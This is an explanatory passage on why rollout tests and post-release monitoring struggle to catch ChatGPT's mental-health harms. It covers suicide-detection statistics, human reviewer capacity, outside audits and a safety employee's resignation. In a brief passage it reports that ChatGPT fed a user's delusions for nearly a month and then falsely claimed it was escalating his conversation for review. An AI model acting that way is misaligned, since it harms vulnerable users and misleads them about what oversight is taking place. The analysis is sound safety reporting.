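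No realistic rollout step can reliably detect a small rise in suicides. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had an update for two weeks, about 65 of them would be expected to die by suicide even without the update. OpenAI would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting a 10% increase, even with immediate and complete records of deaths.

Once everyone has the new model, a company without a holdback can only compare the present with the past. At the rates in the invented example, about 162,000 ChatGPT users would get a harmful reply every two weeks under the old model. Chance would typically change that total by only about 0.35% from one two-week period to the next, but exams, holidays, a celebrity's suicide or an adjustment to the grader could change it by much more.

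Large changes are still visible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses about mental health by 65% in recent traffic. Chance or a change of season would not easily explain a fall that large, but if such responses rose by 5% after another update, the cause could easily be something other than the update.

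Monitoring can also help individuals, which an A/B test can't do. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. A company that acted on such flags in the first days could send the conversation to a safer model or suggest a break. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for review.

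Human reviewers can check only a small part of the traffic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If each reviewer could assess 200 people a day, OpenAI would need about 840 reviewers just for the users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and more to handle false alarms.

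Outside organisations sometimes find problems that remain after launch. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that promised safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens were not working (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Such checks can lead a company to fix a product, but only after teenagers have started using it.

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he criticised the company's reliance on looking for problems after release and then improving the safeguards. Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that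 it continues to improve its safety measures.
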